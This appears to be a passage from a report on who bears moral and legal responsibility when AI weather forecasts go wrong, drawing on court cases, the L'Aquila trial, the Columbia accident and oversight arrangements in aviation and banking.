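The rules for certifying autopilots encouraged this by counting an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gave the pilot a specified time to take over. The pilot was therefore the only part of the system that could officially fail. A four-minute override window could shield an AI weather model from blame in the same way. After the Atlas/Centaur accident, which involved no AI, investigators similarly concentrated on the weather officer's "go".

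But the nearest person sometimes deserves part of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, the car's own automatic braking was switched off, and the safety driver was looking down just before the crash. Elish doubts that anyone should expect a safety driver to take over at the last moment, but her concept doesn't show how to measure the driver's share of the blame.

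The operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that the publicity followed months of investigation. The forecaster is in a worse position than the technicians because he did notice something. His doubt makes him partly responsible, but it also makes it easy to blame him for everything else.

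### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask how to design systems so that people stay in control of and responsible for them. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and they set two conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that a system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts. It must still respond correctly when the facts change, and a good record in familiar conditions doesn't prove that it will. One cited example is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on its test photographs, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The wind model may have a similar fault. If it nearly always predicts a steady wind, it will be right on most days but will fail to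 predict the shifts that showers cause.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and realises that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Tracing can fail when these two kinds of understanding are split between different people. The developers may know that their model misses wind shifts near showers, but assume that catching those shifts is the forecaster's job. The forecaster may accept that job without knowing about the weakness.

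A person can also be responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car but is responsible for drinking before driving. Similarly, pilots who rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system have a duty to check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do, and its designers have a duty to make that check possible. If the forecaster had known for months that nobody could finish the override form in time and never mentioned it, he would bear some responsibility even though he was powerless on the day. If he had complained and his managers had done nothing, the responsibility would be theirs.

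The account has two weaknesses as a guide to blame. First, it leaves open whose reasons the system should respond to. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) aims to resolve an ambiguity in the framework. Second, tracing requires only one person anywhere in the chain to have the right understanding. A developer asleep in another city could meet that condition while the forecaster on duty has no control, so we still need the conditions in Sterz's list to judge the forecaster.

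### The drone experiment

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether restricting people's choices changes how responsible they feel. They recruited 280 people online and kept data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. After 30 seconds the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather or a low battery. When the video ended, six possible actions appeared, such as flying higher or landing. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

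A simulated AI greyed out some of the actions, leaving participants with six, four, two or only one to choose from, depending on their group. The correct action was always available in the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People with one option felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. They also felt they had less influence over the crash and understood it less. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that people with one option also felt less autonomous, and that this difference grew over the rounds.

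People with one option decided faster and more accurately over the first nine rounds, while the other groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. This doesn't show that the one-option group had better judgement, because the only action they could select was the correct one. They could fail only by rejecting it or running out of time.

The paper is inconsistent about whether people shifted the blame to the AI. The abstract reports no difference between the groups in how responsible they judged the AI to be, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options (H = 11.35, p < 0.01, in a test that compares ranked ratings). The text doesn't make clear whether people with one option blamed the AI more or less. If they blamed it more, they may have shifted responsibility to a machine that can't bear it; otherwise, they may have thought nobody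 was to blame.

Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. The final round doesn't support this, because none of the six actions could have prevented the crash, so nobody had a meaningful choice. By Sterz's conditions, no participant was responsible for it. People with several options still felt responsible, so they judged their position less accurately than people with one option did. Past mistakes may explain part of the difference, because people with several options had made more errors in earlier rounds and so had more reason to think the last crash was also their fault.

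An employer could therefore make staff feel responsible by offering them choices that change nothing. Faas and colleagues also warn designers about this temptation. The forecaster had two options, to accept or override. If he reacted like the participants, he would feel responsible for the injuries even if he could never have finished the form in time.

The participants were not trained overseers, the drones were simulated, and a crash harmed nobody. Participants rated only themselves, the AI and its developer, so the experiment can't show how much they would have blamed the organisation that deployed the system. It also measured only what people felt, not whether they were responsible.

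### Who is to blame for the forecast?

Suppose the override form takes three minutes, so the forecaster had barely enough time to finish it. The verdict differs between the positions, and it also depends on whether anyone knew about the model's weakness near showers. Matthias, Sparrow and Elish did not write about weather forecasts, so their rows extend their arguments to this case.

| Position | The developers knew but told nobody | Nobody could have known |
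|---|---|---|
| Sterz and colleagues | The developers, and the forecaster if he knew his doubts were often right | The forecaster, on the same condition |
| Matthias | The developers, for not warning users | Nobody |
| Sparrow, by analogy with artillery | The developers, for not warning users | Whoever chose to use the model |
| Elish | Look first at the developers and managers | Look first at the managers who set the deadline and the paperwork |
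| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The developers, who left the forecaster unable to do his job | Anyone whose earlier choice left him unable to do it, or nobody |
| Deployers remain answerable | The weather service must explain, and can pass blame to the developers | The weather service must explain, even if nobody deserves blame |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the forecaster is responsible when nobody could have known of the model's weakness. Matthias holds that the model's error was beyond anyone's control. Sterz and colleagues judge the forecaster by whether he could have reduced the risk, which he could do without understanding the model. Their view fits forecasting better, because forecasters regularly correct models whose errors they can't explain.

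The forecaster could also have phoned the safety officer, without filling in a form, and told her that the model's estimate was 1% but that he thought the risk was higher. The call would have taken less than a minute and left the decision with the person entitled to make it. So he is to blame for keeping his doubt to himself, even if the override was a pseudo-option, but not for the model's error. If the service's rules also forbade the call, most of that blame belongs to the people who wrote the rules.

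## Legal liability for a wrong forecast

The people injured in the propellant leak could have a strong moral case against the weather service and still get no money from it. In the United States, they would have to find someone the law allows them to sue, then prove that this person was careless and that a careful forecast would have prevented the harm. *Someone to Blame* (Klein, 2003) cites an attorney who analysed the reported cases on negligent forecasts, all of which predate AI weather models, and found that plaintiffs had lost nearly all of them.

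### Why the government is hard to sue

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress gave general consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the government liable for its employees' negligence under the law of the state where the negligence occurred, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*. Two of the Act's exceptions protect forecasters.

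The discretionary-function exception covers decisions that require judgement about policy, such as how to spend a limited budget, even if the official abused that discretion. The misrepresentation exception blocks claims based on false information from the government, even if the error was careless. Klein and Pielke (2002), in *Bad Weather?*, conclude that these exceptions would probably defeat most claims over federal weather forecasts.

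### The fishing boats and the broken buoy

On 21 November 1980, two lobster boats, the Sea Fever and the Fairwind, left Hyannis, Massachusetts, for Georges Bank after the National Weather Service had forecast good weather. The first gale warning came at 5 a.m. the next day, when the boats were already in the gale and the wind direction made it impossible to turn back. At 11 a.m. the service forecast winds of 40 to 50 knots, but the Sea Fever was already in winds of more than 70 knots and waves of 30 to 40 feet (9 to 12 m). The Fairwind sank and three of its four crew died. A fourth man died when a wave swept him off the Sea Fever.

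A weather buoy on Georges Bank had been sending erratic wind readings since September, so the government had stopped passing them to forecasters. Two possible replacements had drifted away, and nobody had tried another repair. At the trial, an expert testified that accurate readings would have allowed the weather service to issue a storm warning on the morning the boats left. The judge found the government negligent and awarded the families $1.25 million.

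The trial judge relied on a 1955 Supreme Court case in which the Coast Guard had let a lighthouse's light go out. The government had no duty to build the lighthouse, but once sailors relied on it, the Coast Guard had to take reasonable care to keep it working. He thought the same was true of a weather service that fishermen relied on.

The First Circuit's appeal judges disagreed in *Brown v. United States* (1986), and the families received nothing. In the lighthouse case, sailors were misled about a fact because the official list showed a working light, but the Weather Service had never announced that the buoy was supplying wind data. The families' real complaint was that the forecast wasn't good enough. The judges feared that if a court could order a better buoy, it could also order "more advanced computers" or more staff, and those choices belong to Congress and the agency.

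This is a convincing reason to keep judges from setting the Weather Service's budget, but a less convincing reason for the government to withhold information. The families also argued that the government should have told sailors about the missing wind data. The judges replied that the government had a policy of not reporting how its "weather computing system" worked or when it changed, and that this policy was also protected. By the same reasoning, the service could replace an AI weather model without telling anyone and owe nothing to a person harmed by the change. The service does publish notices of such changes, though *Brown* gives it no financial reason to do so.

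One of the three judges agreed with the result on narrower grounds. He thought the government must maintain any component that it provides and that people rely on, but that the fishermen had relied on the forecast as a whole, not on the buoy.

### Is the choice of an AI model protected?

The clearest test comes from a case about a 2003 plane crash in Georgia, in which insurers blamed the Weather Service for failing to warn of severe turbulence in clear air. In *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States* (2009), the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, asked whether the official had a choice or a rule prescribed what to do, and whether any such choice was of a kind that could involve policy.

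The service's instructions required meteorologists to issue a warning once they had concluded that severe turbulence was occurring or likely. The government conceded that this step was mandatory. But reaching that conclusion required judgement, because meteorologists had to weigh different kinds of data. The court also found that this judgement involved policy considerations, including the cost of forecasting and the danger of issuing too many warnings, and it ruled against the insurers.

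Choosing an AI weather model would almost certainly pass both parts of this test. The agency has to weigh accuracy, speed and cost, and an AI model closely resembles the "more advanced computers" in *Brown*. A forecaster who compares the model with the radar and wrongly prefers the model has also exercised judgement.

The exception shouldn't protect the government if a forecaster skips a check of the model that a rule requires, because the rule left him no choice. For example, an instruction might say that forecasters must compare the AI forecast with the latest radar before every marine forecast. If it only advises them to use the radar "as appropriate", the exception probably does protect the government. An agency can therefore keep its immunity by writing vague instructions, although forecasters would probably catch more errors with firm ones.

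Neither court had to consider a fully automatic forecast. The Eleventh Circuit based its decision on the meteorologist's subjective evaluation, and an automatic forecast would involve no meteorologist. The government could reply that officials used their judgement when they decided to automate. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, written when the *Brown* families asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, argued that deciding whether there is enough information to issue a forecast is "obviously" discretionary. That argument would cover a decision to trust the model, but it is weaker for a software fault that nobody decided to accept.

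The families would have had a better case if the service had broadcast an AI estimate of the missing data as a reading from the buoy. That would have been a false statement of fact, as with the lighthouse. But the government could then have invoked the misrepresentation exception.

Plaintiffs have done better when they claim that an official failed to pass on weather information. Baum's *Legal Implications of Forecasting* describes *Gill v. United States*, where a court held that air traffic controllers must give pilots accurate and complete weather information, because pilots depend on them for it and have to follow their directions. But in a later crash case, summarised in FindLaw's *Glorvigen v. Cirrus Design Corp* (2009), the court held that a complete briefing need not contain every detail from every source.

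### Proving that a forecast was negligent

Some courts have judged the forecast itself. In *Bartie v. United States* (1963), Whitney Bartie sued over the deaths of his wife and five children in Hurricane Audrey, which killed more than 400 people in Louisiana in June 1957. At 4 p.m. on Wednesday, the Weather Bureau placed the storm about 300 miles south of Lake Charles, moving north at about 10 miles per hour. The Bureau expected the centre to reach the coast late on Thursday. Many families planned to leave on Thursday morning, but by then the water had arrived.

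The coast was about 265 miles from the storm, so at 10 miles per hour the centre would have arrived at around 6:30 on Thursday evening. It arrived at about 9 in the morning, after 17 hours, having averaged nearly 16 miles per hour. At the forecast speed, it would still have been about 95 miles from the coast. According to the expert whose evidence the judge accepted, the average error in a 24-hour forecast was then 100 to 120 miles. The error that helped to kill Bartie's family was therefore ordinary for 1957, and the judge found that the forecasters had done as well as anyone could expect at the time. He also found that the advisories had not conveyed how urgently people needed to leave, but the government still won the case.

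Courts judge forecasters by the skill of their time, so better models can raise the standard they must meet. In 2025, the Hurricane Center's 24-hour forecasts in the Atlantic were off by an average of 31 nautical miles (36 miles). A 95-mile error after 17 hours would now be unusual enough to need explaining, but it still wouldn't prove that anyone had been careless.

*Chanon v. United States* (1972) shows that a family must prove more than that a forecast was wrong. A shrimp boat, the Gulf Wind, sank off Texas in a sudden storm in 1969, and both men on board died. The federal trial judge accepted that the Weather Service had to take due care, but he held that a wrong forecast, "standing alone", is no evidence of fault. He found that the service's methods were reasonable and that it did not need a recording device every half mile across the Gulf of Mexico.

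The families also said that the men relied on a radio station that never broadcast a late forecast of stronger winds. The judge wasn't persuaded that the men had relied on the station, since they might have been hauling in their nets while it was on the air. He also thought the new forecast was too similar to the earlier ones to have changed what experienced sailors did.

Causation would be easier to prove in the propellant case. The safety officer's limit was 5%, so she would have stopped the transfer if she had received a sound forecast of 10% instead of the model's 1%. If she had written that limit down beforehand, the record would help the injured people prove this.

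Proving carelessness would still take more than one bad outcome. Klein's examples of negligence include using instruments with known defects, failing to warn of known hazards and relying on untested software with serious errors. For an AI weather model, the best evidence would be test results that the service ignored, or a long series of clearly miscalibrated forecasts. The forecaster's unspoken doubt about the 1% would also help the injured people's lawyers if they learned of it.

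### Private forecasters

A private forecaster has no sovereign immunity, but one who broadcasts to the public may owe no legal duty to individual viewers. In June 1997, Charles Cobb went boating in Florida after watching a forecast on The Weather Channel that mentioned no bad weather. A storm threw him from the boat and he drowned. His estate sued for $10 million in *Brandt v. The Weather Channel*, and the court dismissed the case. It held that broadcasters do not owe a duty to everyone who might rely on a forecast, that such a duty would discourage free speech, and that Cobb had no contract with the channel.

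A paying client is in a stronger position. Klein and Pielke found no published decision on a client's claim over an inaccurate private forecast, so they reasoned from cases about other professionals. A court would probably ask whether the forecaster had used the skill normal in the profession, including methods that recognised forecasters widely accept. At first, this favours the older models, because a company that relied only on a new AI model with no track record could have trouble showing that its method was accepted. Once most forecasters use AI models, a company that ignores them will have to do more to justify that choice.

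Contracts can create duties that the general law doesn't. Baum mentions a company that a court held liable for failing to provide the forecasts and warnings it had contractually promised a customer. A client who wants a person to check the AI forecast should therefore put that in the contract.

Contracts can also limit what the forecaster pays. A clause might cap damages at $100,000 even if a missed storm costs the client $5 million. Courts generally allow such limits for ordinary negligence, though Klein and Pielke note that judges interpret them strictly and often reject them when the forecaster acted recklessly or had much more bargaining power. Klein and Pielke consider professional insurance better protection. They also warn companies against exaggerating their accuracy, which may attract customers but can help a plaintiff in court.

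### An AI vendor behind a government forecast

If the government is immune, the injured person may try to sue the company that supplied the government's AI model. The company can sometimes use the government contractor defence, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). In that case, a Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward.

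The Court held that a supplier of military equipment is protected from a claim about its design if three conditions hold:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Suppose the Air Force requires a vendor to train a hurricane model to minimise squared error. The vendor warns that this will make the model underestimate the strength of storms, and the Air Force accepts the model anyway. If a hurricane then turns out much stronger than forecast, the vendor has a good defence. The defence is poor if the Air Force specified only how fast and accurate the forecasts had to be, and the vendor chose the training method. Requiring a warning for this defence also gives vendors a financial reason to disclose the weaknesses they know about.

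The defence generally doesn't cover a stock product, as the Court repeated in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A vendor that sells the same model to the Air Force, airlines and shipping companies would therefore struggle to use it. A vendor to the civilian Weather Service might not be able to use it either, because *Boyle* concerned military equipment and lower courts have disagreed about extending it beyond that.

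*Hencely* also limits protection for contractors in war zones. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan set off a bomb that killed five people and permanently disabled Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him. The Army found that the contractor, Fluor, had failed to supervise the operative as required. The Court held, by six votes to three, that federal law does not block a claim over conduct that the military neither ordered nor authorised. A forecasting contractor that ran an unapproved version of its model would be in a similar position.

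The dissenting judges feared that such lawsuits would put military decisions on trial, because contractors would defend themselves by blaming the military. That worry is realistic for forecasts, because a vendor would almost certainly say that a weather officer had reviewed its output and a commander had accepted the risk. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in a summary of the ruling, notes that Congress could pass a law to protect contractors.

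To recover damages from a vendor without this defence, the injured person must still show that the model was defective or the vendor careless, and that the vendor owed a duty to someone who was never its customer. A disclaimer in the vendor's licence may stop the Weather Service from suing, but it may not bind a fisherman who never agreed to it.

### Losses in a commercial launch

Commercial launches have their own rules, which can determine who pays even if no one establishes who made the mistake. In the earlier example of a rocket destroyed by lightning, the launch company lost the rocket, the customer lost its satellite, and debris sank a fishing boat.

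The customer can't recover the satellite's value from the launch company. Under the U.S. Code, a launch licence must require the company, its customers and their contractors to waive claims against each other. Each bears its own property losses and is responsible for injuries to its own employees. The government and its contractors join a similar waiver for losses above the insurance the launch company must carry for government property. If Atlas/Centaur-67 had flown under these rules, the satellite's owner would have had to bear the loss or claim on its own insurance.

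An AI forecasting company hired for the launch would probably benefit too. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* defines contractors to include service suppliers who are involved indirectly. It is less clear whether the definition covers a developer who published a model's weights online and never knew about the launch.

The boat's owner is a third party and has not waived any claims. The launch company must carry insurance for claims like his, in an amount based on the FAA's estimate of the "maximum probable loss". For third parties, this is the largest loss with a probability of at least 1 in 10 million. For government property, the cut-off is 1 in 100,000. The required insurance can't exceed $500 million for third parties and $100 million for government property.

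If the FAA required $200 million of third-party insurance and the debris did $900 million of damage, the insurers would cover the first $200 million. The government could pay the other $700 million, but only if Congress provided the money. The government can pay up to $1.5 billion above the insurance, adjusted for inflation since 1989, but it does not cover losses caused by the company's wilful misconduct. The arrangement was due to expire in September 2025, but the defence bill of December 2024 extended it through September 2028, according to SpaceNews.

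The boat's owner still needs a successful claim or a settlement. But because the policy also covers the government and the contractors, he doesn't need to work out whether the model, the weather officer or the launch director was at fault. The drawback is that a careless forecaster may never have to explain the error in court.

### Why service members can't sue

The soldiers in the helicopter example would have no such insurance. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that service members can't use the Federal Tort Claims Act to sue over injuries "incident to service". If an Air Force forecaster carelessly missed the dust and a helicopter crashed, the injured soldiers and the families of the dead could receive military benefits but couldn't sue the government for damages.

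The U.S. Supreme Court created the rule itself, since the text of the Act has no such general exception. In *Beck v. United States* (2025), the Court declined to reconsider it in a case about an airman killed in a road accident on his base, though Justice Sotomayor called *Feres* difficult to justify and Justice Thomas dissented. The rule was still in force in August 2026. It affects about 1.33 million people on active duty and 770,000 in the National Guard and reserves, according to *The Feres Doctrine* (2026), a brief by Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against the rule.

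Congress could change the rule but has made only limited exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Feres Doctrine* describes one, a 2022 law that lets people exposed to contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine base, sue the government.

*Feres* protects the government but not its suppliers, which is why Hencely sued Fluor. If soldiers die because of a wrong AI forecast, the vendor may be the only party their families can sue, even if an Air Force officer made the worse mistake.

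### The L'Aquila trial

Forecasters can also face criminal charges. For months before April 2009, small earthquakes frightened people in L'Aquila, in central Italy. On 31 March, experts from the national commission on major risks met there. That day, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. When the interviewer suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine, he agreed. The science didn't support his claim, since small tremors do not make a large earthquake less likely.

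Early on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter and causing injury, alleging that they had assessed the risk carelessly and given the public incomplete and falsely reassuring information. They didn't accuse them of failing to predict the earthquake, which nobody could have done. Relatives testified that their families usually went outdoors after a tremor but stayed inside that night because of the reassurance.

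In October 2012 the trial judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists abroad protested that Italy was punishing researchers for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but reduced his sentence to a suspended two-year term. Italy's highest court confirmed both outcomes in November 2015.

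The protesters were wrong about the charge, but the first verdict was still troubling because it punished the scientists for a message that came mainly from an official. In the final result, the blame falls on the official who told the public there was no danger. The equivalent for an AI forecast would be an official who receives a 2% chance of a toxic cloud reaching a town and announces that, according to the model, it cannot happen. That announcement would be false even if the forecast were perfectly calibrated.

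### Product liability and AI

A new EU Product Liability Directive is due to cover software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It deals with compensation, while the EU AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence, and the company can't use a disclaimer to avoid liability to the injured person.

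These rules would have helped the families in *Chanon*, but they have large gaps for weather forecasts. Only individuals can claim, and not for property used exclusively for work, so a satellite's owner could not claim for its loss. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. Under the directive, information is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A company could argue that its software worked properly and only the forecast, which is information, was wrong. The claimant would answer that the software's purpose is to produce forecasts. The claimant seems to have the better argument if a fault in the model caused the error, but no court has yet applied the new rules.

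The closest recent decisions concern chatbots. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger for wrong advice from its website's chatbot, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The ruling was preliminary, and it leaves the same uncertainty about forecasts as the European directive does.

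### Who pays

The table applies US law to four invented cases.

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The National Weather Service relies on an AI model that misses a storm, and a fishing crew drowns | The families | A forecaster broke a mandatory rule, or the families prove a claim against the vendor |
| A private forecaster's AI model misses a storm, and a client loses $5 million | The client | The forecaster was careless or broke the contract, and then pays up to any valid cap |
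| A wrong forecast contributes to the loss of a commercial rocket, and debris sinks a boat | The rocket company and satellite owner bear their own losses, and the launch insurance covers the boat | Damage to third parties exceeds the insurance, and Congress funds the rest |
| Soldiers die in a helicopter after an Air Force forecaster passes on a vendor's wrong AI forecast | The families, apart from military benefits | The vendor sold a defective stock model or departed from its instructions |

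## Accountability arrangements proposed and tried

Lawsuits over forecasts rarely succeed, and those that do are decided years after the harm. Organisations can also hold people accountable for a forecast through their own rules, which set in advance who approves a model, who keeps the records and who may object. Few such rules exist for AI weather models, so most of the evidence comes from spaceflight, aviation and banking.

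The propellant transfer, where the forecaster let a doubtful 1% stand when the true risk was 10%, is a useful test for each arrangement.

### Approval for a named use

An organisation can require an official to approve a model for a particular purpose before anyone relies on it. The US Department of Defense does this for its simulations and calls it accreditation. The FAA does something similar when a launch company names its plume model in a licence application.

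The approval has to name the use because the same model can be good at one task and poor at another. Based on its record so far, an official could reasonably have approved version 1.0 of NOAA's AIGFS for forecasting tropical storm tracks but not intensity. Approval for either use would not cover forecasting the wind at a propellant tank.

For that use, the official would need to compare the model's forecasts with wind readings from the site. Suppose she had readings from 50 days with showers, and the model had given a 1% chance of a wind shift on each. The probability that the wind shifted on at least three of those days would be 89% if the true chance was 10%, but only 1.4% if the model's 1% was right. Fifty days of readings would therefore probably have exposed the error, if someone had thought to separate the showery days from the rest.

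A new model version or a new use should trigger a review. In the Khamisiyah study, such a rule would at least have required someone to sign off on using plume models outside their intended range.

Approval can fail when the approvers are under pressure. In January 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new statistical model of how much one trading office might lose in a day. The new model cut the office's reported risk by about half, at a time when the old one showed the bank over its limit. The bank's task force later found evidence that the reviewers had rushed under pressure from the office. It also found a spreadsheet that divided by a sum instead of an average. The model did not cause the office's loss of about $6 billion that year, but it understated the risk.

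A rocket company would welcome an AI weather model that predicted fewer violations of launch weather rules, so the person who approves the model should not work for anyone who gains from the launch.

### A log that includes unspoken doubts

After the propellant accident, an investigator would want to know which version of the model ran, what data it started from, what it predicted, whether anyone changed the forecast and what the safety officer heard. The investigator can rerun the forecast with the model's weights and inputs. If the forecast came from an ensemble that uses random numbers to vary its members, the investigator also needs a record of those numbers.

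Many services would naturally log only the overrides, but this gives a distorted picture. Suppose a forecaster doubts 40 out of 1,000 forecasts, overrides 10 of them and lets the other 30 stand:

| | Number | Forecaster was right |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts that led to an override | 10 | 8 |
| Doubts the forecaster kept quiet | 30 | 12 |
| All doubts | 40 | 20 |

Managers who looked only at the overrides would conclude that the forecaster's doubts are right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. They would also not learn of the 12 errors that were noticed but never corrected.

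The service could avoid this by having forecasters enter their own probability before they see the model's. That takes a few seconds and applies to every forecast, so it doesn't single out forecasters who disagree with the model. In the propellant case, the log would have contained the forecaster's higher estimate beside the model's 1%, and software could have alerted the safety officer that the two were on opposite sides of her 5% limit.

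Logs lead to a review only if someone sets the trigger in advance, such as a monthly calibration check or any day when the forecaster and the model differ widely. There is no good evidence that logging alone reduces errors. But comparing forecasters with the automated guidance in the 1970s required logs, and comparing them with an AI model now does too.

### A named owner

In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance that banks should keep an inventory of their models and make owners accountable for how the models were used and how well they performed. Under a similar arrangement, the owner of an AI weather model would tell forecasters about its known weaknesses and could withdraw it from use. A forecaster who found NOAA's contradictory notes about the AIGFS would know to ask the owner about them.

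A single owner is not enough when one organisation uses another's model. The AIGFS's owner at NOAA can answer for how well it predicts storms worldwide, but has no way of knowing that an Air Force planner is using it to choose a landing site. The Air Force would need its own owner to answer for that use.

Putting two people formally in charge of overseeing the same system can also diffuse responsibility, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) found when they documented a hypothetical AI hiring system in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. An owner who can't withdraw the model is just a convenient person to blame, another moral crumple zone. Nobody seems to have measured whether naming owners makes forecasts safer.

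### NASA's technical authority

On 16 January 2003, insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke up on its return two weeks later, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the engineers had been required to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, the same reversal of the burden of proof as before the Challenger accident.

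The board recommended an independent authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA eventually adopted a system with separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. A programme manager who wants to accept a risk to human life needs these authorities to agree that the risk is acceptable and the people who will face it to consent. If the manager and the authorities disagree, the dispute goes up both chains of command, if necessary to the head of the agency. Anyone who believes a decision is seriously wrong can also file a formal dissent and get an answer from higher management.

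The system had a public test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come off the fuel tank again. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not contest his decision, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

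The safe return does not show that Griffin was right, but everyone knew who had objected, why, and who had accepted the risk. Those things were far from clear before the Atlas/Centaur launch in 1987.

It is harder to show that the system prevented accidents. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without a loss. NASA had lost two shuttles in the 113 flights up to and including Columbia's last. Even if the risk had stayed at that level, there was a 68% chance of 22 flights without a loss, (111/113)²², so the record is consistent with no improvement.

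For an AI weather model, the equivalent would be someone outside both the modelling centre and the operation who could refuse to approve it. A formal dissent would also have been a suitable way for the propellant forecaster to raise his complaint about the override form, if he had filed it weeks earlier.

### Reporting without blame

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain ridge near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance to approach the airport allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

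NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send safety warnings to NASA, which removes the names and passes the warnings on. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it generally waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

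Protecting people who report errors can greatly increase the number of reports. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that made reporting in aviation confidential and largely free of punishment. In the first year, its air traffic control company, Naviair, received more than 900 reports from controllers, compared with 15 the year before. The increase shows that controllers had left a great deal unreported, but not that flying became safer. Voluntary reports also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors go unreported.

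Confidential reporting conflicts with accountability, since people harmed by a forecast want to know who made the mistake and a confidential report hides that person's identity. Aviation partly resolves the conflict by treating accidents differently. Under that approach, on a day when nothing leaked, the propellant forecaster could have reported without risk to himself that he had let a doubtful 1% forecast stand because the form took too long. After the leak, a review could question him by name.

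The protection should also be limited to the person who reports. If ten forecasters complain about the form and the managers do nothing, the managers should have to explain why. A weather service could remove the forecasters' names from the reports but keep a signed record of how managers responded to each report.

### How air traffic control combines them

Gaube and colleagues divide human oversight into three layers: people who watch the system as it runs, people who look for patterns over weeks or months, and people who check that everyone follows the rules. One of their examples is air traffic control, where AI tools predict the paths of aircraft, warn of collisions and suggest new routes.

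A wrong wind forecast can make the software misjudge when two aircraft will cross. A controller who notices that the radar doesn't match the prediction can override the suggested route, change part of it, ask a pilot or supervisor to check, or switch off that function and work by hand. Controllers and supervisors both have the authority to override the AI immediately.

The system logs every action, along with the conversations between controllers, supervisors and pilots. Designers can also log the steps inside the prediction, including the wind estimate it used, so that engineers can trace an error to that estimate instead of blaming the route software or the controller. Engineers review trends every week or month, and a safety incident triggers an immediate review. Compliance staff, who are separate from the people running operations, can demand evidence or suspend the system. A changed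 version often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before it goes into use.

Gaube and colleagues list two weaknesses even in this arrangement, a heavy workload and uncertainty about whether the controller or the supervisor should act. Aircraft also can't stop in mid-air while people investigate, so many centres keep a basic backup system for landing them.

Specialists wrote the example description to see whether the framework was practical. They did not measure the framework's effect on safety. They define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, and the framework has not yet been shown to do either.

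### What weather bodies have set out

Weather organisations have published more about principles than about who answers for a particular forecast. The most detailed example is *Adoption of Ethical Principles for Machine Learning in the Meteorological Domain* (Benn-Maksimovic, Schmidt and Mahendran, 2026). ECMWF hosts this white paper, but the authors work for Atos, a technology company, and the paper does not bind ECMWF.

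The paper starts from a general catalogue of six aspects of trustworthy AI. For weather and climate forecasting, it keeps reliability, safety and security, fairness, and transparency, and drops data protection and human control. Its guidelines for developers also leave out accountability, because accountability has less to do with developers' everyday work.

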